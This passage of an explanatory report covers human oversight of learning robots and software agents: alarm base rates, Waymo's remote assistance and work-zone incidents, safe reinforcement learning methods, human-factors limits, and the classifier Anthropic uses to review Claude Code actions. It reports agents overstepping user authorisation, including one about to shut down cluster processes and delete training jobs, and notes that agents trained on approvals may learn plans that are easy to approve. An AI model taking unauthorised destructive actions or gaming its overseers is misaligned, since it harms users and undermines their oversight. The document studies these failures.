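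For half of the calls to signal real danger, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 with no loss of detection. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then usually misses more dangers. A call budget like ThriftyDAgger's doesn't solve this either. If the robot calls on 1 per cent of steps and only 0.01 per cent are dangerous, at most one call in a hundred can signal real danger, however good the detector is.

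A second detector that reviews every alarm can reduce false calls to the operator. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about half of the remaining calls would be real. Two programs trained on similar data will probably share some mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

The coding-tool company Cursor instead lets the agent try to fix a problem before involving the user. Its classifier reviews only actions that need judgement in context and blocks about 4 per cent of those. The agent then gets an explanation and can often find a safer way to do the same thing. Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7 per cent of conversations. That rate makes the workload bearable, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions got through.

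### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a machine-gated system on public roads. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If a call takes a minute and the assistants are busy half the time, each can take 30 calls an hour:

70 × 30 / 3,000 = 0.7 calls per car per hour

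The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so the staff could handle roughly one call for every 11 miles. This estimate does not measure how often the cars actually call. If each call took 15 seconds, each car could make 2.8 calls an hour.

The arrangement works because the assistants do very little. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), they do not monitor or drive the cars. A car sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes when it could proceed alone, and keeps driving while it waits. An assistant may suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject the suggestion. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and then the assistant moves on to another car. The car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

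An answer that takes seconds comes too late for a car that has two seconds to react, and Waymo does not intend these calls for avoiding collisions. The car has to brake or swerve by itself. Waymo reports in its letter that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles, but most of this difference must come from the car's own driving rather than from the people it calls.

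The actual number of calls is not public. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often people assist their vehicles. Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret, the driverless truck company Aurora said only that it varies, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that such numbers could mislead. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity a fleet of this size has.

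Spare capacity matters because cars may all call at once. If 300 cars did so and each call took a minute, 70 assistants would need more than four minutes to answer them all. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo later said that many of its cars had requested confirmation at the dark junctions, and that the backlog had delayed answers and added to congestion.

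A car therefore needs a safe fallback for when nobody answers. Aurora's trucks, for example, are designed to make a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway. This fallback doesn't help if the vehicle never calls the operator.

### A coding agent that stops to ask

A software agent can usually wait for an answer, which makes calling the operator much easier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These stops also rose faster with complexity than interruptions by users did.

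This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is uncertain, but Anthropic acknowledges that it does not show that the agent stops at the right moments. Most stops had little to do with danger. The agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent. It asked for approval before acting in only 11 per cent.

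Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, but by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

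Anthropic's plausible explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for moments when they are needed. But not every interruption is a safety measure. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the average beginner from the start. And a count of interruptions can't show how many harmful actions users overlooked.

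Claude Code has since moved further towards automated approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces the request to approve each action. It lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another route. Experiments have tested whether people read approval prompts carefully enough to be a better safeguard.

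The usage study also suggests a way around the base-rate problem. Of nearly a million actions sampled from agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions an hour would call the operator about eight times an hour if it called before every irreversible action. It would only have to recognise that it was about to send an email, not predict whether the email was harmful.

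### Dangers the agent does not recognise

An agent can't call the operator about a danger it doesn't recognise, and the worst dangers may be the ones it misses. For example, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which the company's cars drove into closed freeway work zones. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them. Near San Francisco, seven drove between the cones, either because they did not recognise the work zone or because they prioritised avoiding other hazards.

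A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to call the operator. A car can also recognise the cones and still choose badly, and if it is certain of its choice, a trigger based on uncertainty won't fire either.

Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. But on 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Neither Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, nor CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports whether any of these cars asked for help. The November cases therefore don't show whether the cars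 failed to call, got no answer in time or received poor advice.

One of the May rides shows why the difference matters. Passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped through a work zone at about 70 miles per hour while police chased it. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) describes a second video by Slade as showing that a remote operator had taken over before the trouble began. That description is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement that its staff never drive the cars, though an assistant may have suggested a path. Slade recalled in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* that the car sped up for roughly 20 seconds, that "no one was picking up", and that a Waymo employee spoke to him only after the car had left the freeway.

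If both accounts are right, the car did call someone, but too early. An assistant who answers a question and returns to the pool won't see what the car does next. Twenty seconds might have been enough for a second call, but at 70 miles per hour the car would have covered more than 600 metres in that time.

One reply from defenders of machine gating is that the agent need not recognise a danger as long as it detects that the situation is unfamiliar, which ThriftyDAgger's novelty signal is meant to do. This would help with a strange object on the road, but less with a closed lane, which can look much like an open one to every copy of the policy.

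A better reply is to base the trigger on information that doesn't depend on the agent's perception. Waymo's June changes included better ways to identify work zones planned in advance, so a car could in principle avoid a closure or ask about it without recognising the cones. They also let remote assistants do more to help a car already inside a work zone. But a list of planned closures can't include a traffic break that the police started a minute ago, and the extra help is useful only if someone learns that the car is there.

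Developers can also add each missed danger to the training data, which should improve the trigger over time. Waymo had done something like this after the spring incidents, but its cars still entered a closure in November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that by 20 November the company had issued another recall, because a car could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and was still working on the remedy. Meanwhile, Waymo continued its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can step in without waiting for the car to call.

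## The case for making the agent safe first

Even a specialist behind the wheel can help only if there is time to step in. The vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second could not have stopped in time when an obstacle came into view 30 metres ahead. If automatic brakes take effect a tenth of a second after the obstacle appears, the same vehicle can stop within 30 metres from any speed up to about 16.8 metres per second. A program that kept it below that speed whenever it could see only 30 metres ahead would have prevented the collision without relying on a person to notice the obstacle.

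On this view, the operator is the last resort. Designers first use safe learning methods, which make an agent less likely to propose dangerous actions, and then add automatic checks to catch many of the dangerous actions it still proposes, so that few reach the operator. This also eases the human bottleneck that Liu and colleagues described, which lets robots train for longer.

Every method here needs knowledge from the designers in advance, such as a model of the robot or a set of recorded failures. How far the operator can step back depends on whether the designers can supply that knowledge, and on exactly what the method then guarantees.

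### Limiting the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost to keep down as well as a reward to pursue. The cost c might be 1 when the warehouse robot falls off the dock and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) and c(sₜ, aₜ) are the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, E is the average over all random outcomes, and d is the limit. The designers have to define what counts as a cost and decide how much of it they accept. The agent learns from experience how the robot and the warehouse behave, so the designers don't have to know this.

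A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price, λ, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = R − λ(C − d)

R and C are the expected total reward and cost under the current policy. The program improves the policy using the current value of λ, the penalty per unit of cost, then raises λ if C is above d or lowers it, though never below zero, if C is below d. Because λ adjusts until the robot meets the limit, the designers don't have to guess the right size for a fixed penalty, such as minus 1,000 points for a fall.

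Suppose the route along the edge earns 100 points per shift but carries a 2 per cent chance of a fall. The inner route earns 80 points and is safe. The designers allow 0.01 falls per shift. At a price of 1,000 points per fall, the two routes are worth the same:

100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80

The best policy within the limit takes the edge route on half of all shifts. It averages 90 points and 0.01 falls per shift. Over 1,000 shifts the robot falls about ten times without breaking the rule, because the rule limits only the average. The average also doesn't show how bad each event is. If the limit is 1 unit of damage per shift, a robot that scratches its paint every shift (1 unit) satisfies it, and so does a robot that causes 100 units of damage once in 100 shifts.

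Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to limits on the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode:

P(the robot stays in the safe set throughout) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability limit differs from a limit on average cost. Suppose each step outside the safe set costs 1. A robot that strays in one episode out of 100, for 50 steps, has an average cost of 0.5. A robot that strays for one step in every second episode has the same average cost, but it is 50 times as likely to stray in any given episode. The probability limit distinguishes between the two robots, but with δ at 0.01, it still allows one episode in 100 to end in catastrophe.

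An agent trained with ordinary constrained learning may break its limit many times before it settles on a good policy. To address this, Mestres and colleagues take the update that would be made for reward alone and choose the closest one that keeps the estimated constraint within bounds. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that starts with a safe policy stays close to the limit throughout training with high probability.

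The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, then ran the policies on the real robot without further training. In simulation, the method caused far fewer violations than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, given the same reward. However, the experiments did not meet all the assumptions behind the proof. The direct limit on probability also tended to stall learning, so the researchers used a cost per step instead. On the squatting task, PPO with a safety penalty did about as well once the penalty had the right weight, but that weight differs from task to task and nobody knows how to pick it beforehand.

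A constrained agent needs an operator most in early training, when it has learned the least about what causes the harmful events its constraint is meant to limit. After training, it still needs one wherever a single such event is unacceptable.

### Checking every action

A shield can give a stronger guarantee because it checks each action separately. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this check with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the program can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. To verify an action, the program works out every state the action could lead to, including under the worst disturbances. Each of those states must be safe and must leave at least one further safe action. Because of the last condition, the shield rejects an action that would leave the robot still on the dock but moving too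 fast to stop before the edge.

The three forms of shield differ in what happens to an unsafe action. Suppose the warehouse robot is near the edge, and turning left would take it over. Its policy would turn left with a probability of 50 per cent, go straight with 30 per cent and turn right with 20 per cent.

- Masking removes "left" before the robot chooses and scales up the rest, so it goes straight with probability 60 per cent and right with 40.
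- Replacement lets the policy choose "left" and then substitutes another action, such as braking or a safe action drawn at random.
- Projection finds the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. If the policy asks for 20 degrees to the left and anything above 5 is unsafe, the robot steers 5 degrees to the left.

Projection can be written as a small optimisation problem, where a is the chosen action and â the one the robot carries out:

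minimise distance(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1

It changes the agent's behaviour as little as possible, but it turns every unsafe choice into an action on the boundary of the safe set, so the robot practises there more than anywhere else. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three forms on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, and none allowed a violation. Agents with replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a small penalty each time the shield intervened improved performance further.

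The guarantee holds only if the model behind φ covers everything relevant that the robot and its surroundings can do. Without such a model, nobody can build this kind of shield. Designers also often narrow the guarantee. For example, they may not count a collision as a violation if a person walks into a robot that has already stopped.

The robot may also stop too often. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) studies an arm that reaches for targets next to a person. At every short step, a shield plans one more step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during that plan and all the space the person could reach. The arm takes the step if the two don't overlap, and otherwise carries out the last stop that passed the check. An arm that starts at rest always has a verified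 stop available, so it can't hit the person while moving, provided the model is right.

In simulation, this shield forced a stop in 2.5 per cent of the agent's steps, and in up to 7.5 per cent early in training. Sudden braking is unpleasant for people nearby and hard on the machine, and recovering from a full stop takes time. Thumm and colleagues therefore added a check of the agent's whole action before it begins. If the action would trigger a stop later, the program changes it to one that won't, by replacement or projection. This cut the stops to about 0.25 per cent of steps, with little or no loss of performance.

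Two simpler remedies did worse. In a navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per stop had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid the shield above all else and fail at its task. A constrained agent with a limit on stops worked in some navigation tasks but never learned a good policy for the arm, even after exhaustive tuning.

A program made these interventions, so the tenfold drop doesn't mean that a person's work fell tenfold. The simulated person also followed recorded movements. The researchers ran the policies on a real arm too and saw smoother movements and fewer stops, but they report no rates. The method also assumes that a stopped robot is safe. That assumption failed in one of their simulated tasks, where a button could change from right to wrong while the robot was touching it, so they left the buttons out of the shield.

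### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function is a common way to define the safe set for projection. The designers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, such as its distance from the edge. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The robot can approach the edge no faster than α times its remaining distance. If α is 2 per second, the limit is 2 metres per second at 1 metre from the edge and half a metre per second at 25 centimetres. The robot therefore slows smoothly as it nears the edge and never reaches it.

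To choose α, the designers have to know how well the robot brakes. Two metres from the edge, the same rule permits a speed of 4 metres per second, and to stop in time the robot must slow by at least 4 metres per second every second. On a wet floor where it can slow by only 3, the robot goes over the edge even though it was within the rule when it began to brake.

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put such a filter between learned policies and two real robots. The filter limits the position, speed and torque (turning force) of the joints and keeps the robot's parts from colliding with each other. It eliminated violations on a seven-jointed arm. On a Unitree H1 humanoid, whose policy had already been trained under safety constraints, it reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second.

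Almost all of that reduction came from torque violations, whose rate fell from 8.97 to zero. The rate of speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80, and it rose to 1.32 under a second version of the filter. This was partly because the manufacturer's model of the robot was off by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could correct it only approximately. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, the filter allowed no violations.

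A humanoid can also fall over while obeying every joint limit. In simulations at a high commanded walking speed, every run with the filter ended in a fall, typically after about 3 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds before an unfiltered run broke a limit. On uneven ground, sometimes no action satisfied all the limits, and the filter had to switch to a fallback without a guarantee. Someone still has to keep bystanders clear of the robot and be ready to cut the power.

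Obstacles are harder to handle than joint limits because the robot has to detect them. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds the barrier from camera and other sensor data while the robot moves, and applies it to a general-purpose policy that turns images and everyday-language instructions into actions. On a benchmark, collision avoidance rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the robot also completed more tasks. The filter ran in real time on a physical arm with moving obstacles and people in its way. The remaining failure rate of nearly 9 per cent is far too high if the obstacle is someone's hand.

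*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points to the same weakness, that a filter can't keep the robot away from something it doesn't detect. The paper tests filters that take their safety rule from a written instruction. The filters reduced collisions, but on a grabbing task and a wiping task the collision rate stayed high when the filter had to infer the danger from images instead of receiving the exact positions of the obstacles.

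### Learning to predict failure

Some dangers are difficult to express as a distance or a speed. Nobody can easily write down at what angle a carton of milk will tip over, but a program can learn it from examples. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the agent into a task policy that pursues the reward and a recovery policy that only tries to reduce risk. A safety critic, which is a network trained to estimate the risk of future violations, decides which of them acts. It learns the estimate Q from the relation

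Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If Q is at or below a threshold ε, the robot carries out the task policy's action. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over. ThriftyDAgger uses a similar estimate to call a person, whereas here another program responds.

The discount factor γ determines how early that happens. If the robot is certain to knock the carton over in k steps unless it changes course, Q is γᵏ. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.2, Q passes the threshold 15 steps before the accident, since 0.9¹⁵ is about 0.21. If the arm needs 20 steps to slow down, the recovery comes too late.

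The critic needs training on examples of violations before it can predict them, and Thananjeyan and colleagues supply these in advance from recorded data. On a real surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, their method's trade-off between successes and violations was about three times as good as the next best method's.

In a more recent version, *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected such examples by steering a robot arm remotely for 30 to 60 minutes per task. They recorded successful attempts, escapes from near-failures, and deliberate failures. The arm used these recordings to learn a task policy, a recovery policy and a model that predicts whether the next few steps will lead to failure. After that, only the task policy kept learning. The arm practised pushing an object past a wall, pushing one around a moving obstacle, and kicking a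 ball on uneven turf, for 50 episodes each. Failures that would need a person to intervene were 73.1 per cent lower on average than in training without this protection. The arm's performance also rose during those episodes, by an average of 11.3 per cent over its starting level.

The comparison on the real arm counts steps spent in failure, so it doesn't directly measure how often someone had to reset the scene. In simulation, the average reduction was smaller, at 43.6 per cent, and about 900 to 3,400 episodes per task still contained a failure over a million steps. Collecting these failures also did little harm. For instance, the researchers only treated the object by the wall as fragile.

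Causing failures deliberately avoids the wait for rare examples that the labour formula assumes, but a car can't be allowed to hit a pedestrian except in simulation. A critic trained on known failures may also not recognise a new one, and then the recovery policy never starts. Even if the policy starts, it can fail. *SafeExplorer*, the method for reducing falls in a simulated four-legged robot, relies on a recovery controller with this weakness and on a safe region that its designers drew by hand.

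### Exploring outwards from safety

An agent can avoid much of this waste if it starts somewhere safe and moves outwards only as it learns. Suppose the warehouse robot's measurements so far are consistent with a stopping distance of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 metres. It stays at least 0.8 metres from the edge and practises braking in the middle of the floor, where it can't fall off the edge. Once only values up to 0.5 metres fit the data, it may go as close as 0.5 metres.

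Vignola and colleagues apply this idea to a whole policy. Their program samples many models of the robot's motion that fit the available data, and it accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays below the limit under every model. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth. The program also requires each new policy to gather a minimum of information, so that the agent doesn't just stay in familiar situations. The formal guarantee can require a very large number of models, but far fewer were enough in their experiments, some of which used real robots.

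Without some prior knowledge of how the robot moves, the method cannot count any policy as safe, including standing still. The designers must supply a rough model, a bound on how wrong it can be, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Gu and colleagues found similar requirements in earlier work: a set of safe starting states, an accurate model of the robot, or a baseline policy whose weaknesses could hold the agent back.

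Another method keeps the safe policy on standby. In the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent explores freely as long as

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

Here Q is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the run. Suppose the budget d is 10 and the agent has used 6. If the discounted estimate for the next action is 3, the total is 9 and the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. When the agent practises inside its learned model of the world, a run ends if the cautious policy takes over, which gives the agent an incentive to find routes that avoid takeover.

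Wendl and colleagues proved that this keeps the agent within its budget in every episode with high probability, and they tested it in simulation and on real hardware. But the budget again limits expected cost, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an individual fall. The guarantee also depends on the cautious policy being safe. An operator therefore has less to do once training begins, but someone has to do more beforehand to check that policy and the model's margin of error.

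### Starting with a policy that already works

That cautious policy usually comes from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Both can keep the clumsiest part of learning away from real people and equipment. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid's policy in simulation, varying the friction, sensor errors and external pushes so that it would cope with differences between the simulated robot and the real one. The real robot then did no exploring.

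A policy trained in simulation may still perform poorly on a real robot. *Recova* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent uses a digital copy of the robot's surroundings to diagnose failures, test ways to correct them and collect training examples. On four real-robot workstations, the policies succeeded in 23.8 per cent of attempts before training on real experience and 77.5 per cent afterwards. Adding learned recoveries, such as putting a displaced object back, raised this to 87.5 per cent. A person gives a demonstration only when no existing recovery fits, which is a good way to save labour. However, the figures measure completed tasks, so a harmless failure counts the same as one in which the robot breaks something.

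Further training can also undo the benefits of a good initial policy. Li and colleagues gave three constrained learning methods the same pre-trained policy as their own method, which has a separate recovery policy. All three ended up with much lower rewards than theirs. In a simulated pushing task, the three scored between 95 and 421 points, compared with 4,594 for the method with the recovery policy. So if a robot that starts out safe continues to learn, someone still has to check that it hasn't lost the behaviour that made it safe.

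### Automatic review of a software agent's actions

A software agent has no stopping distance, but designers can still restrict what it can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps the agent from accessing files or networks outside it. Like a shield, it has the drawback that someone has to define the boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that tasks which need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

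Auto mode, the company's alternative to approval prompts, sorts actions by risk. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without further review, since reading changes nothing and the user can undo an edit. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. Its fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

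The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. It has to check whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent tries to delete matching branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

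After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually either finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. False alarms do little harm, since the agent often needs only one more attempt, without any action from the user.

In its first published tests, in 2026, Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

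| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 actions) | Real overeager actions missed (52 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An action is overeager if the agent, in trying to help, goes beyond what the user allowed. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 examples, the miss rate is uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite its history. Attempts to fix this through better instructions did more harm than good.

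Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and stricter rules. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work in a code project, the classifier is now given information on whether there is any. Before code leaves the computer, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Auto mode now blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them, so the user has to switch modes or run the command personally.

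Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. A controlled experiment has compared the classifier with 1,053 human testers. But the company's August article gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it is unclear how far the changes have reduced the original rate of 17 per cent.

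It does report on real use in May and June. A safety system flagged some sessions, and 2.4 per cent of the flagged sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The result is encouraging, but the comparison isn't a fair one, because users weren't assigned to a mode at random and may have given the agent different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm.

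At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

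## The case against relying on an operator

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally assumes that a user who looks at a dangerous command will recognise the danger and refuse. Sceptics doubt this. They argue that automation makes even careful people worse at overseeing machines, because it takes away their practice and leaves them with long stretches in which nothing happens. On this view, the operator becomes a weaker safeguard as the agent gets better, so a safe design has to work even if the operator does nothing.

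### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. The operator then has to do a job they no longer practise.

An experienced plant operator can change a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, which makes the task harder than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel,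 but an emergency leaves no time for that.

Monitoring is also hard for operators. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An automatic system may also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

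Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the least practice. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

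*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to software agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person who approves an agent's actions usually also wants the task finished. They have to follow plans, commands and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them, and after enough prompts they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. If developers then use these approvals to train the agent, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

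One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which suggests some adaptation. The evidence that months of work with agents erode people's skills is still thin, because much of it comes from self-reports and early studies of chatbots. There is stronger evidence that attention fades within a single session.

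### False security and misplaced blame

Operators can also fail when they have enough time. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers decisions that people can make slowly, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. It examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, others require that a person have the final say, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

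Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged the matches correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States overruled algorithms, they often did so to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result sometimes increased people's trust in wrong answers. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania did override many of their algorithm's errors, but Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that requiring human oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt.

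Such a requirement also affects who takes the blame. The crumple zone at the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that an operator can absorb the blame for an accident in a similar way, protecting the reputation of the technology and its designers. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a related reading was misleading. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

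Even if the operators made mistakes, Elish's point implies that replacing or punishing them would have left the control room just as confusing for the next shift.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take control. Takeover time runs from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It discusses a collection of 520 cases from earlier studies, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

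*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) explains that each of these values is the average for one experimental condition, and that only one exceeds 8.7 seconds. The range of nearly 20 seconds therefore depends on a single outlier. But an average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took, and Liang and colleagues note that a sizeable minority of drivers take much longer than the mean.

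These times are long compared with the time available in a moving vehicle. At 10 metres per second, with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the operator had 2 seconds. If the brakes engage 2.72 seconds after the obstacle appears, the same vehicle can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h) or less. If they engage after 8.7 seconds, the limit is about 3.3 metres per second (12 km/h).

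Defenders of relying on an operator can answer that people respond faster when they have to. Drivers tend to take longer when the car gives them longer, so a slow response to a request that leaves plenty of time is weak evidence of how they would respond in an emergency. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, drivers responded in only 1.14 seconds on average. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. A request that comes too early is also a problem, because the driver may take it for a false alarm.

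But a quick first reaction doesn't mean the driver has the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. In the slowest of the 540 cases, regaining control took more than 21 seconds after the button press. Some cars also issue the takeover request far too late. In tests with real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two car models issued it only about half a second before they left the lane.

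On ordinary roads, drivers often take over without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the shortest time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed) was lower in the five seconds after that moment than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

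This finding shows that the riskiest moment can come after the operator has taken control, so a time budget that ends with the operator's first movement is too short. These drivers had noticed something and stepped in, often before the assistance switched off. The finding doesn't show that they made things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to work.

### Looking at the danger without acting

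A driver supervising an automated car can fail to intervene even with hands on the wheel and eyes on the obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised cars that drove very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and the drivers' own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

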